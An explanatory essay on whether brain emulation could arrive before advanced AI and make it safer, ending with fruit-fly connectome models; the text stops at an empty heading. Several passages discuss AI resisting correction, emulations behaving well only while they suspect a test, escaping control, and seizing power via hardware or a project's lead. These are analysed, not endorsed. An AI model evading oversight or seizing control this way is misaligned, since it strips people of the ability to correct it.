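# Whole-brain emulation as a route to safer AI when AI may arrive first

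## What brain emulation is and why its timing matters for AI safety

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a particular brain into a computer. Researchers would scan the brain finely enough to capture its cells and the connections between them, then build a program that simulates their activity over time and so behaves as the brain would have. A working emulation of a human brain would be a digital person, with the original's memories and the ability to do the original's job. Nobody has made one, or a fully faithful emulation of any animal. Much of the interest in the idea comes from people who worry about artificial intelligence and hope that digital people, being human in character, would make the arrival of very capable AI less dangerous. However, AI of that kind will probably arrive before emulation does.

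Most of the vocabulary comes from two sources. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) turned the results of an Oxford workshop into a technical roadmap, and writers on the subject still use its definitions. The phrase "digital people" comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who published two essays on the blog Cold Takes in July 2021. In the companion essay, *Digital People FAQ*, the phrase covers both copies of living humans and digital beings not copied from any brain. The narrower sense of a human emulation that thinks, remembers and acts as a person is the one that matters for AI safety, because the hope for safer AI depends on copying a human brain.

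### Neurons, synapses and learning rules

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Two neurons communicate at a synapse, a junction with a gap of 20 to 30 nanometres. At most synapses, a spike makes the sending cell release a chemical that makes the receiving cell more or less likely to spike. A synapse's strength is the size of this effect, which varies widely between synapses. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them.

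Synapses change in strength with use. A burst of activity can make a synapse more or less responsive for a short while, and slower processes alter it over minutes or hours. Over longer periods, neurons also grow new connections and prune old ones. The processes behind these changes are called learning rules, or plasticity. An emulation with a perfect connectome but no learning rules would be like a patient who remembers everything up to the day of the scan but can't form new lasting memories.

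A connectome, or map of a nervous system's wiring, has not been enough to emulate even a worm. *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published its connectome in 1986. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom noted that the field still lacked detailed measurements of those neurons' electrical behavior, probably because such small cells are hard to probe. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons (2025) surveyed the digital worms built since then and found that even the worm "can't really crawl".

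### Recording, mapping and modelling

Schons, a physician who led a large review of the field, divides the work of emulation into three tasks.

Recording means measuring the activity of living neurons. The most common method for large numbers of cells is calcium imaging, in which researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons glow when active, then film them through a microscope. Calcium imaging takes 1 to 30 frames a second, but following individual spikes requires closer to 200. According to Schons, the best recordings cover roughly 80% of the neurons in a zebrafish larva, 2% in a mouse and 0% in a human, rounded to the nearest whole number. Ethical and technical limits rule out most genetic tools in people, so researchers depend on implanted electrodes, which typically record a few hundred cells.

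Mapping produces the connectome, and with present methods it requires a dead brain. Technicians preserve the tissue, slice it extremely thin and photograph each slice with an electron microscope at a resolution of 10 to 20 nanometres. Software aligns the pictures into a volume and traces each neuron. It still splits single neurons into pieces and merges separate ones, so people have to check the tracing. This takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a complicated mouse neuron. By late 2025 there were complete maps of eleven animals, all of them worms or fruit flies.

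Modelling turns these data into software. Each neuron becomes a set of equations containing parameters, which are numbers that set properties such as how fast the neuron recovers after firing. A crude model treats the neuron as a single point, while a detailed one divides it into compartments and can need 50,000 parameters. The modeller also has to supply a virtual body, because without one the brain has nothing to sense or move. But the parameters often outnumber the measurements available to set them. Several incompatible settings may then fit the same recordings equally well, and the modeller can't tell which one describes the real brain.

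The 2008 roadmap divided the job differently, into scanning, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. It had no separate stage for recording from the living brain, because Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that researchers could learn to infer a neuron's function from its structure. They listed this among their main uncertainties. If structure does reveal function, software trained on recordings from small animals might be able to interpret a human scan. Otherwise, emulating a person would seem to require recording that person's neurons on a scale far beyond any existing method.

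A deeper uncertainty is how much detail a model needs. Engineers can emulate an old computer without simulating the currents in its circuits, because its logic does not depend on the electrical details. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they assume that brains have it at some level. Most participants in the workshop guessed that the right level lay between a network of spiking neurons and a model that also tracks chemical concentrations inside each cell. According to the roadmap, emulation is infeasible if no such level exists.

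### What does not count as an emulation

People often use "emulation" and "simulation" interchangeably, but the difference matters here. Sandberg and Bostrom offer a strict version. Describe a brain by its state x(t) at time t, and let I stand for its inputs and O(t) for its outputs. Then

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where f is the rule that carries the brain from one moment to the next and g turns its state into behaviour. A program has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, given a matching start and the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is also the same as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of states. In words, a simulation gets the behaviour right, and an emulation gets it right for the same reasons the brain does.

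No emulation of a real brain could meet the strict standard, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, and tiny initial errors would grow until the outputs diverged. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation is then allowed to act differently from the original, as long as the original might have acted that way.

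A model built from average data for a species does not emulate a particular brain, however large it is, because it has no individual animal's memories or habits. The roadmap describes a way to test for this difference by training an animal, scanning it, and checking whether the program still shows the trained response. The mathematician Jianfeng Feng and colleagues at Fudan University have run a model with 86 billion neurons, using an MRI scan of Feng's own brain to guide the density and connectivity of the cells. An MRI scan cannot pick out single neurons, let alone synapses, so the model is missing most of what Feng has learned.

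Brain-inspired AI, also called neuromorphic AI, uses the brain's methods without copying a particular person's brain. An engineer who worked out how the cortex learns so much from so few examples could build that method into an ordinary AI system. The resulting system might be extremely capable and have no human motives. This is a problem for advocates of emulation, because the same laboratory work could advance both emulation and brain-inspired AI.

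A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next word in a text. Schons points out that with enough of a person's writing, it will reproduce that person's phrasing and opinions very well. By the definition above, the result is a simulation, since nothing inside it corresponds to the person's neurons. That might not matter to someone who wants a convincing correspondent, but it matters for safety because a good match on past writing is weaker evidence about what the system will do in situations the writing never covered.

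### The safety problem and the order of arrival

Developers shape a modern AI system's goals indirectly, by training it, which means adjusting its internal numbers until its behaviour looks right. This can leave the system with goals that fit the developers' intentions in familiar cases but depart from them elsewhere. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value, and existing methods for doing it are unreliable. Failures are a nuisance in a weak system, but they are more worrying in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, and still more so in superintelligence, which would far exceed the best people at nearly all of it. Software with those abilities could copy itself and outthink its overseers, and if its goals were wrong, it would have reason to stop anyone from correcting them.

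An emulation's main attraction is that it would start with a human being's motives, though these wouldn't guarantee good conduct. The careers charity 80,000 Hours notes in *Whole brain emulation* that people can be selfish and cruel, and that ordinary motives might not survive in such a strange environment. Still, humanity has long experience with human motives and almost none with an AI's.

The argument for speeding up emulation applies the idea of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order. For example, vaccine plants that can respond to a new virus within weeks do far more good if they exist before cheap tools for designing viruses, so a funder might pay for the plants now and not the design tools. Both technologies may come eventually, but the funding is meant to make the plants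 come first.

In June 2022, Effective Altruism Forum user GMcGowan applied this reasoning to emulation in a short post, *Digital people could make AI safer*. GMcGowan argued that digital people would share many of software's advantages, such as speed and easy copying, while keeping human values, so a world that already had them would face less risk from AI. GMcGowan called the post speculative and listed objections, including that the neuroscience might lead AI developers to better algorithms.

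One commenter saw only a small chance of getting digital people before AI, because digital people look a long way off, while AI might be distant or very near. But the commenter thought the neuroscience could be useful long before anyone emulates a whole brain. For example, high-bandwidth brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals between a brain and a machine, might help with alignment.

GMcGowan conceded much in reply, agreeing that aiming for digital people is a bad plan if AI is coming soon, but was unsure how soon is too soon. GMcGowan added that anyone who wants interfaces should pursue them directly, since the best route to a digital person is unlikely to be the best route to an implant.

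That reply seems right for brain-computer interfaces. A company making implants for paralysed patients doesn't need to section an entire brain or trace every neuron. The reply is less convincing when the early benefit is something emulation needs anyway. Sandberg and Bostrom sorted the technologies emulation requires by who else would pay for them. Demand from video games and supercomputing would fund faster processors regardless, but handling large amounts of brain tissue and automatically identifying cell types and synapses had few other backers. If a map of a particular brain circuit turned out to be useful for alignment, pursuing it directly would mean paying for much of the same equipment.

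Early results could also do harm. GMcGowan thought that neuroscience which helps people build AI is probably bad, because it only brings the danger closer, and another commenter thought this was a decisive objection to the whole proposal. The forum post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers must make partial emulations before a whole one, and that AI developers can use the partial ones. GMcGowan suggested copying the brain while trying not to understand it too closely. The roadmap partly supports this, since it distinguishes knowing how the parts behave from knowing why the whole works. But Sandberg and Bostrom also concede that building an emulation requires some understanding of function, if only to know which data to collect.

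### Before AGI, before superintelligence, before a moratorium ends

Whether emulation could come "in time" depends on what it has to precede. GMcGowan had AGI in mind, as did Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, who asked in an earlier talk, *Whole Brain Emulation as a platform for creating safe Artificial General Intelligence*, whether emulation could be made to come first as a long-term safety strategy. If it did, digital people would be at work before the first AGI existed, when they could do the most to shape it. This deadline is also the hardest to meet, because human scientists would have to do the neuroscience without an AGI to help them. 80,000 Hours thinks the attempt could be extremely valuable if other forms of AI look very dangerous and the research makes emulation substantially more likely to come first. Someone could therefore accept the danger and still reject the plan because they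 doubt the research would change the order.

Emulated people who arrive after the first AGI could not help make it safe, but they might help with its far more capable successors if they arrive before superintelligence. Karnofsky wrote in 2021 that neuroscience did not seem anywhere near ready for emulation, but he thought digital people might arrive within decades because advanced AI could speed up science so much. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, called emulation relatively promising to attempt with early AGI, but warned that understanding pieces of the brain could produce brain-inspired AGI before anyone emulates a particular person. The early AGI would also have to be trustworthy enough to do the neuroscience, and the gap before superintelligence would have to be long enough to use. If AI improves itself from AGI to superintelligence in a few months, there may not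 be enough time to scan anyone's brain.

The remaining deadline is political. A moratorium, meaning an enforced international halt to the development of more capable AI, would let work on emulation continue, but emulation would have to arrive before the halt broke down. Slow progress might even be an advantage. In the discussion *Digital humans vs merge with AI?*, Nathan Helm-Burger counts the slow pace of work towards digital humans as a reason to think it safer, which makes sense only if AI does not arrive first. No such halt is in force, and its terms would matter as much as its length. Feng's crude model needed a supercomputer with about 14,000 graphics chips and still ran 120 times slower than a living brain. A moratorium's inspectors would be looking for machines like that, so the governments that signed it would have to decide in advance whether a laboratory emulating brains could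 keep them.

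## The proposal to have emulated people build safe AI

The talk by Salamon and Shulman is still the clearest statement of how emulated people might make AI safe. Salamon delivered it at the AGI-11 conference in August 2011 (*AGI-11 Conference Mountain View 3-7 August 2011*), and MIRI (2014), the research institute where both then worked, released the transcript. In the conference abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of respondents thought emulation would make the arrival of AGI safer. The respondents were Singularity Summit attendees, so they weren't a random sample.

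An emulated person would have most of the powers that make AGI hard to handle, including speed and easy coordination with its own copies. It would have more trouble improving itself, because a brain isn't divided into separate modules that engineers could upgrade one at a time. The plan relies on emulations having human motives, since Salamon and Shulman thought that most goals an artificial mind could have would lead it to rearrange the world in ways that kill us.

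People could also prepare for emulations in a way they can't prepare for an unknown AI design. Psychologists know a good deal about human beings, so a project could choose its volunteers and design the institutions they would work in years before the first scan. Later, it could repeatedly test an emulation from the same saved state, then give it a narrow role where its behaviour was predictable. Salamon illustrated this with the Panopticon, a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching, but acknowledged that moral objections might rule it out.

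### Four thousand years of research in four

Speed is what would make the plan useful in an arms race. If a project is L years ahead of its nearest rival and its emulations think s times as fast as a biological brain, each of them gets

T = s × L

years of subjective time before the rival catches up. Salamon and Shulman took L from the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. At a thousandfold speed, four years become 4,000, and at a hundredfold speed they become 400. A short lead would still be worth something, since six weeks at a hundredfold speed is about eleven and a half years. With enough hardware the project could also run many copies at once, each on a different part of the problem.

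But emulations with 4,000 subjective years to think could not do 4,000 years' worth of experiments. If testing an idea means training an AI model for a month, an emulation running a thousand times faster than a human waits 83 subjective years for the result. Salamon saw an advantage in the difference in speed, because the AI programs under study would seem slow to the emulations watching them. In the abstract, Salamon adds that so much thinking per unit of computing power would favour deep theory over brute force. This reasoning made sense when most people who worried about AI expected the solution to be theoretical. Much alignment research now consists of experiments on trained models, and a team of fast emulations would spend a lot of its extra time waiting for results.

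The proposal also requires the lead to last. An emulation is a file that could be stolen, and Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expected the incentives to pirate emulations to exceed those for any existing software, because their labour would account for so much of business spending. A rival who stole one would have the same workers at the same speed, and the 4,000 years would shrink to the time the theft took.

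Salamon and Shulman themselves thought a world of emulations would be unstable. Emulated researchers could build AGI faster than biological ones, so such a world would eventually end in AGI or a permanent halt to research. The stable outcomes they could see were extinction, totalitarianism, and a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Before then, copies of a single person might seize power by buying up hardware or hacking into it. A government could save its emulated officials while they were loyal and keep restarting them from that point. Competition could also erode human values if firms learned to separate job skills from the rest of a personality and ran only the skills. Salamon thought the odds were probably better with emulation than without it, but said that whether anyone could make it arrive before AGI was "the part that I'm most uncertain about". The talk concluded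 only that the idea was worth investigating.

### Benefits without a head start

The arguments in GMcGowan's 2022 forum post are about what an ordinary world with many digital people in it would be like when AGI arrived. They don't depend on a single project with a long lead.

One argument is that human oversight would become cheap. Training an AI system on human judgements takes a lot of human time, and digital people could supply the judgements faster and in greater numbers. Eth (2017) had already made this point in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence and the Importance of Nanoscale Neural Probes*, using the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think roughly a thousand times faster than humans do. The argument holds only if running an emulation costs less than hiring a person, which may not be true of the first emulations.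 GMcGowan also argued that AGI would have less of an advantage over a society whose members could copy themselves and think quickly.

The claim that digital people would reduce the demand for AI is weaker. They could do much of the work that companies want AI for, so each company would have less reason to invest in it. But GMcGowan conceded that digital people would also speed up economic growth and, unlike AI, would need rest and fair treatment. If AI's share of investment halved while the economy grew tenfold, spending on AI would still rise fivefold.

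The most original argument is that a society with digital people would have reasons to monitor large computers closely, which a government would also need to do to catch a dangerous AI project. Digital criminals could copy themselves, and digital citizens would be terrified of being held captive on somebody's private server. But GMcGowan admitted that digital people might change society so fast that its politics became less able to cope with AI, so the monitoring might not be in place soon enough.

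### Bostrom's two transitions

The most thorough assessment is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). For the sake of argument, Bostrom sets aside the danger that emulation research would produce brain-inspired AI instead, and asks whether a real emulation would be safer than AI. He identifies three supposed advantages and has doubts about all of them.

People would understand an emulation's abilities better than an AI's, because they have long experience of human strengths and weaknesses. Bostrom accepts this for an unmodified emulation, but nobody knows how a human mind would respond to changes meant to make it more intelligent. He thought careful programmers might design an AI whose response to modification was easier to predict. The comparison now favours emulation more than it did when he wrote, because developers train their AI systems and then struggle to understand them.

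The second supposed advantage is that emulations would have human motives. This depends on a very accurate copy, and even a perfect copy might behave badly if someone enhanced its intelligence and it saw a chance to rule the world.

The third is a slower takeoff, a longer interval between human-level and vastly superhuman machines. Emulations would probably use computing power less efficiently than AI, so they would have less spare hardware to expand into, and they might outdo people only in speed and numbers. Bostrom isn't sure this makes the takeoff slower. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 27* includes a note that the arrival of emulation might be unusually abrupt, which seems plausible, because a nearly finished emulation may be useless while a finished one can do a person's whole job. A slow takeoff would also make many powers more likely to end up sharing control, and Bostrom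 doubts that this would be good.

His main objection is that emulation would not be the end of the story. Mature AI would be more powerful than any emulation, so a world that gets emulations first still has to get through the arrival of AI afterwards. A world that gets AI first faces one dangerous transition, because mature AI would make emulation obsolete. Let r(E) be the chance that the arrival of emulation causes an existential catastrophe, r(A) the chance that AI causes one if it comes first, and r(A|E) the chance that it causes one in a world that already has emulations. Emulation first is safer only if

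r(E) + (1 − r(E)) × r(A|E) < r(A).

Suppose, for illustration, that r(A) is 20%. If emulation carries a 5% risk of its own, emulated people have to cut the later risk from AI by a fifth, to below about 16%. If emulation carries a 15% risk, they have to cut the later risk by more than two thirds, to below 6%.

Bostrom thinks the transition to AI would be less risky if emulation came first. Emulations would be closer to AI in speed and number than biological people are, and those copied from unusually able people might be better at the technical problem of making AI safe. They could also make good use of a lead over other projects. By his calculation, a project six months ahead whose emulations run 100,000 times faster than a biological brain would have 50,000 years of thinking time, and it could have as much time as it liked if it used the six months to take control of the world. But he can't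 say whether these gains outweigh the added risk of the emulation transition, and he thinks developing emulation first is attractive only to someone quite pessimistic about biological humanity's ability to manage AI.

He also notes that emulation would come with plenty of warning, because much laborious scanning and modelling must come first. In 2014 he was confident that it was at least fifteen or twenty years away, so money spent on speeding it up matters mainly if AI comes late. If someone were sure that emulation would come first anyway, hurrying it would be a mistake, because a later arrival would leave more time to prepare for superintelligence of any kind.

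He ends with the conditions under which promoting emulation is most attractive:

- One is very pessimistic about people solving the control problem for AI.
- One is not too worried about brain-inspired AI, about many powers sharing control, or about the second transition.
- One expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time if nobody intervenes.
- One wants superintelligence neither very early nor very late.

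Many people who worry about AI would now accept the first condition, but the third is much harder to accept because AI looks close and human emulation does not. This reasoning assumes that future people count equally with those now alive. Bostrom says that someone who cares mainly about the living has more reason to hurry, because most of them will otherwise die before any of these technologies can help them.

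Eth answers Bostrom by arguing that r(E) is small. In 2017 there were already seven billion beings with human-level intelligence, and none had taken over the world. If an emulation were dangerous, its messy brain would slow its self-improvement and give people time to stop it. Emulation would therefore matter mostly through its effect on the later arrival of AI. Eth thinks that if a team of fast, able emulations could not build safe AGI, biological people would be even less likely to. He favours speeding up emulation only if this doesn't raise the chance that brain-inspired AI comes first.

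Comparing emulations with seven billion people is not very reassuring, because none of those people could make a million copies of themselves or think for a century while their opponents slept. Eth's argument that the arrival of emulations is safe assumes they are like ordinary people, but his argument that they will solve alignment relies on their extraordinary abilities. Both arguments could hold if the emulations were reliably good people.

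### Whether a copied person would be trustworthy

An emulation might be able to do useful work before it is accurate enough to trust. The summary of Bostrom's chapter in *Superintelligence 27* suggests that preserving human values might require a more accurate copy than economic usefulness does. Damage to the frontal lobes, for example, can ruin a patient's judgement and self-restraint while leaving memory and test scores almost untouched. Eth is more hopeful, since brains tolerate small disturbances and psychiatrists know how to look for antisocial tendencies. But if the modellers got one type of synapse slightly wrong, the error would occur everywhere in the brain at once, and its effect might be more like that of a drug that never wears off than that of a small injury.

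The emulations' living conditions are another concern. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would wait a week for an answer that took its supervisor ten minutes. Its only real company would be other emulations, many of them copies of itself. The full plan would have emulations live this way for thousands of subjective years, and no human institution has kept to its founding purpose for nearly that long.

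Resetting is meant to prevent drift, but it also reduces the benefit of extra research time. A researcher who returns to the same saved state every week can't build up knowledge except by reading notes that earlier copies left behind. Shulman suggests saving a new state after a copy has learned what its task requires. This preserves the learning but allows some drift to build up with each new saved state. Developers would have to decide how much of the project's 4,000 years to give up for safety, and if they were in a race, they would be tempted to give up very little.

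Eth expects the first emulations to be better than average people, because the public would take an interest in who gets copied and most people would rather give such power to someone more ethical than themselves. That may be true if the public gets a say, but in the arms race that Salamon and Shulman described, a government or company would choose, and it might care more about loyalty. Eth concedes that in a mature market, profit would be a much stronger influence than ethics. He draws on Hanson's prediction in *The Age of Em* that emulated workers would be more patient, more law-abiding and less prone to mistakes than people today, all good qualities in someone building AGI. But Hanson also predicts a fiercely competitive economy, in which firms might skip safety work to stay ahead.

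The best evidence of an emulation's good character would come from testing. A project could offer the same saved person ten thousand different chances to lie, steal or escape, and the person would remember none of the earlier ones. The project would then know more about that person than any employer has known about an employee. But anyone familiar with the project would suspect that a chance to seize power was staged, so good behaviour in the tests might be partly caution. The same suspicion might keep an emulation honest after the tests ended, but only until it found a way to be sure that a chance was real.

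### Clans of copies

When many copies are made of one person, that person's character matters more. Shulman's 2010 paper is about what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A superorganism could save a worker at their most alert, make a fresh copy for every short task, and delete each copy afterward. It could also train thousands of copies in different ways and keep only the best. Emulations who objected to deletion could not use these methods. Since cheap copying would push wages down to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage in productivity could let superorganisms crowd everyone else out.

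They would also make frightening armies. Shulman imagines a war in which whoever strikes first wins but loses 90% of its population in the retaliation. A clan that can replace its dead from saved copies might regard that loss as routine, though it would be a catastrophe for ordinary people. A ruler could also staff the police with copies of one loyal officer, one for every resident if necessary, and replace the copies before their opinions changed. Such a police force could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

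The same loyalty could help keep the peace by letting two hostile countries enforce a ban on dangerous AI with joint teams of inspectors, each side contributing copies it trusts. After every inspection, both countries would return the inspectors to an earlier saved state so that they could take no military secrets home. This would help AI safety, because fear of spying is one reason arms treaties are hard to verify. Shulman advises choosing and shaping the earliest emulations with great care, since everything later might descend from them.

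Hanson, in his reply *Shulman On Superorgs*, thinks this overstates how well loyalty scales to large groups. Evolution and human organisations both produce strong shared values in small units, such as a body or a work team, and much weaker ones in large units such as nations. Copies that do different jobs will adapt to those jobs, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind, so a clan that keeps restarting from a single version gives up a lot of innovation. Most of the gains from cooperation can be had more easily through property, contracts and trade, especially since an emulation could agree to the terms of its copies' lives before they exist. Hanson expects copies of the same worker to cluster in the same trade, but sees no reason for the clusters to grow until one runs the world.

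This seems right as economics, but it is less reassuring about a coup. Someone planning a coup needs only enough soldiers and officials who won't defect, and only for a while. A clan that would slowly lose to its competitors in an open market could still win if it abolished the market first.

### What emulated workers would be owed

The resets and tests treated so far as safety measures look very different from the emulation's side. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional emulation, Emma, whom a company builds in 2080 after a series of AI disasters has led governments to ban larger AI models. The company stages escapes and lets Emma believe that she has reached the outside world. When she makes a choice it dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again. It attaches fear and stress to unwanted thoughts until she stops having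 them. It finds that she does office work best when she thinks she has just woken from a nap after a nice holiday, so it keeps returning her to that moment.

Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in this treatment. The company creates Emma for its own purposes, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, spies on her, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and denies her any political voice. They add that a mind so unlike ours might suffer in ways nobody would recognise. Much of this follows from the plan to test and reset emulated workers. Testers learn much less from a subject who knows she is being tested, so testing requires deception. Every reset deletes whoever the emulation had become since the last save.

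A defender might reply that Emma could have a good life overall and would not exist otherwise. Bradley and Saad doubt that the market would pay for good lives, given how few people pay extra for humanely raised meat. They also think that being kind to someone doesn't justify wronging her, just as getting a colleague a pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. And pleasure given to a later copy doesn't benefit an earlier one who suffered and was deleted.

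The harder reply to answer is that extinction would be worse. Bradley and Saad are suspicious of harming outsiders for the greater good, and they point out that if every company excuses itself by citing less scrupulous rivals, those excuses create the race the companies complain about. They don't rule out that something could justify such treatment. But the lesser-evil defence works only if the treatment reduces the danger, and Bostrom couldn't establish that developing emulation first is safer.

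The original plan handles consent better than Emma's story does. The company assembles Emma from the averaged scans of thousands of volunteers, so nobody exists to give consent until the process that shapes her answers is well under way. Salamon and Shulman had in mind a copy of one particular adult, who could agree beforehand to resets, confinement and surprise tests, as soldiers agree to exercises. Bradley and Saad's worry that consent might not last still applies, because a copy can change its mind after a subjective year in a sealed laboratory. It's also unclear what the volunteer would be agreeing to. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly more than a third thought the traveller survives, and slightly fewer thought the traveller dies. If the traveller survives, deleting a copy that has a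 recent backup may be no worse than forgetting an evening, but if the traveller dies, a project that resets its staff every week is killing them each time.

Bradley and Saad argue that the problem remains even if you doubt that software can have experiences. They think it reasonable to put the chance that Emma is conscious and has moral interests at 50% or more, and unreasonable to put the chance that her interests matter as much as an ordinary person's below 1%. Even 1% is a lot, because a thousand emulations working for 4,000 subjective years each would live through four million years in total, and 1% of that is 40,000 years of possible mistreatment.

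People who would mistreat emulations could also come to own them. A commenter on GMcGowan's post wanted to slow the research down because they thought that once digital minds exist, a sadist could easily create large numbers of them in extreme pain. GMcGowan replied that the only question was whether digital minds come before or after AGI, and that the threat would push governments to police computers more closely. This is a fair answer if digital minds are coming anyway, but it doesn't address the abuse that could happen before the policing works.

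A project could treat its emulations decently by letting them refuse a reset, talk to outsiders and quit. But a dishonest emulation would use those freedoms to escape the project's control, so a project that grants more of them depends more on having chosen the right people and copied them accurately.

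## The fruit fly emulations of 2024 to 2026

The fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, is the easiest animal from which to judge how accurately anyone can copy a brain today. In October 2024 FlyWire, a Princeton-led project, published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Correcting the software's tracing of the neurons took 33 person-years, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). The connectome is in effect a table whose entry Aᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i.

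Simulating a brain from a table of its connections requires a rule for how neurons turn incoming signals into spikes. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used about the simplest rule available. They modelled each of the 127,400 neurons in an earlier release of the FlyWire map as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit. Incoming spikes raise or lower the neuron's voltage, which then leaks back towards a resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and its voltage resets.

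### The equations and their numbers

For neuron i, let vᵢ be its voltage and gᵢ its current input from other neurons. The model follows both through time:

dvᵢ/dt = (gᵢ − (vᵢ − V₀)) / T and dgᵢ/dt = −gᵢ / τ.

V₀ is the resting voltage, −52 millivolts. Whenever neuron j fires, gᵢ jumps by an amount wᵢⱼ after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds. The input then fades quickly (τ is 5 milliseconds), and the voltage follows it more slowly (T is 20 milliseconds). If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, and its voltage drops back to −52 and stays there for 2.2 milliseconds. The size of the jump is

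wᵢⱼ = ± Aᵢⱼ × W,

where the sign is plus if neuron j excites its targets and minus if it inhibits them, and W, the effect of one synapse, is 0.275 millivolts. With these values, a single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so a neuron normally fires only when many spikes reach it within a short time.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Same for every neuron? |
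|---|---|---|
| Which neurons connect, and by how many synapses | Measurement, from electron microscope images | No |
| Whether a neuron excites or inhibits | Prediction, by software that examines the same images | No |
| Resting voltage, threshold, time constants, delay | Earlier fly experiments and models | Yes |
| Effect of one synapse (W) | A fit to the fly's response to sugar | Yes |

The least certain part of the model is the sign of each connection, meaning whether it excites or inhibits. Software predicts which chemical each synapse releases, and a neuron is classed as excitatory or inhibitory based on the majority of its predictions. About 7% of neurons probably release dopamine, serotonin or octopamine, which can change how other neurons respond, but the model treats them all as ordinary excitatory cells. Glutamate is a bigger concern because it can excite or inhibit in flies, and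 Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they tried the opposite assumption, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

The model also leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between cells, hormones and learning. Its neurons do not fire until the experimenter stimulates some of them, whereas many neurons in a living fly fire spontaneously.

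### From a taste of sugar to a moving mouthpart

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the folding mouthpart it feeds through. The signal starts in taste neurons on the legs and the tip of the proboscis, enters the feeding area of the brain, and ends at motor neurons that work the proboscis muscles. One of these motor neurons, MN9, lifts the rostrum, the largest segment of the proboscis. *Motor control of Drosophila feeding behavior* identifies this lift as the first step of the extension and finds that the taste neurons probably reach the motor neurons only through other cells. A model therefore can't carry the signal from the taste neurons to MN9 unless it has the intermediate wiring roughly right.

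Shiu and colleagues made the sugar-sensing neurons on one side of the model fire at 10 to 200 spikes a second and recorded which other neurons responded. Of the model's 127,400 neurons, 45 responded at the lowest rate and 455 at the highest. Both copies of MN9 fired, and the one on the opposite side fired faster, which fits the way a living fly bends its proboscis towards food.

To check that the wiring was responsible, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths at random. MN9 fired in every run with the real connectome but in only one of 100 shuffled ones. This comparison favors the model a little, because they had built in the basic response by using the real map to choose a value of W at which strong sugar input would drive MN9 at about 80% of its maximum. The model's other results are more interesting, because they did not tune it cell by cell.

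They next stimulated each of the 200 most active neurons by itself, then silenced each in turn while the sugar input continued. They found 47 neurons that respond to sugar and can individually make MN9 fire. MN9 also seems to depend on 14 of them. Earlier experiments had identified ten cell types that respond to sugar and can extend the proboscis. The model correctly predicted the sugar response for all ten and the effect on MN9 for eight.

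### The tests in living flies

The largest test used optogenetics, which switches on chosen neurons with light. Shiu and colleagues bred flies in which one cell type at a time carried a light-sensitive channel, fixed ten flies of each kind to a glass slide, shone a red laser on them and watched for the rostrum to lift. They tested 106 cell types in the feeding area this way. The model predicted that activating 11 of these would lift the rostrum, and 10 did. It predicted no effect for the other 95, but four of them also lifted it.

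A smaller experiment is more impressive because nobody knew the answer beforehand. Some taste neurons carry a receptor called Ir94e, and earlier work had suggested that they attract flies to weakly salty food. In the model, these neurons suppressed MN9 instead, but they couldn't stop the response to strong sugar, which bitter-sensing neurons could. Living flies behaved the same way. Switching on the Ir94e neurons made fewer flies reach for a weak sugar solution, but the flies still responded to one 20 times as strong. Switching on the bitter-sensing neurons stopped them from responding to either.

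The model also did well on a circuit for cleaning the antennae, which has almost nothing to do with feeding. Two groups of touch neurons connect directly to a cell that triggers grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. In the simulation, only the first group activated the cell strongly, and calcium imaging in living flies showed the same thing. Based on the synapse counts alone, one would expect both groups to activate it. Three inhibitory neurons probably cancel the second group's effect, but nobody has yet tested this in a fly.

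The model's errors often came from something it left out. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis, probably because Phantom silences another cell that normally suppresses the response. All the model's neurons start silent, so Phantom has no activity to suppress. Another cell type, Usnea, seems to work through neuropeptides, chemical signals that can travel outside synapses and that synapse counts don't reveal. Disabling a gene that neurons need for processing neuropeptides had the same effect on the fly as silencing Usnea.

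The 2024 model is a good partial emulation of a few innate reflexes. It's surprising that wiring, a predicted sign and one fitted number are enough for this. But Shiu and colleagues chose feeding and grooming because both have well-understood inputs and outputs, and success with them may be weak evidence that the model would work for behaviour that depends on mood, memory or continuous background activity.

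### How Eon gave the brain a body

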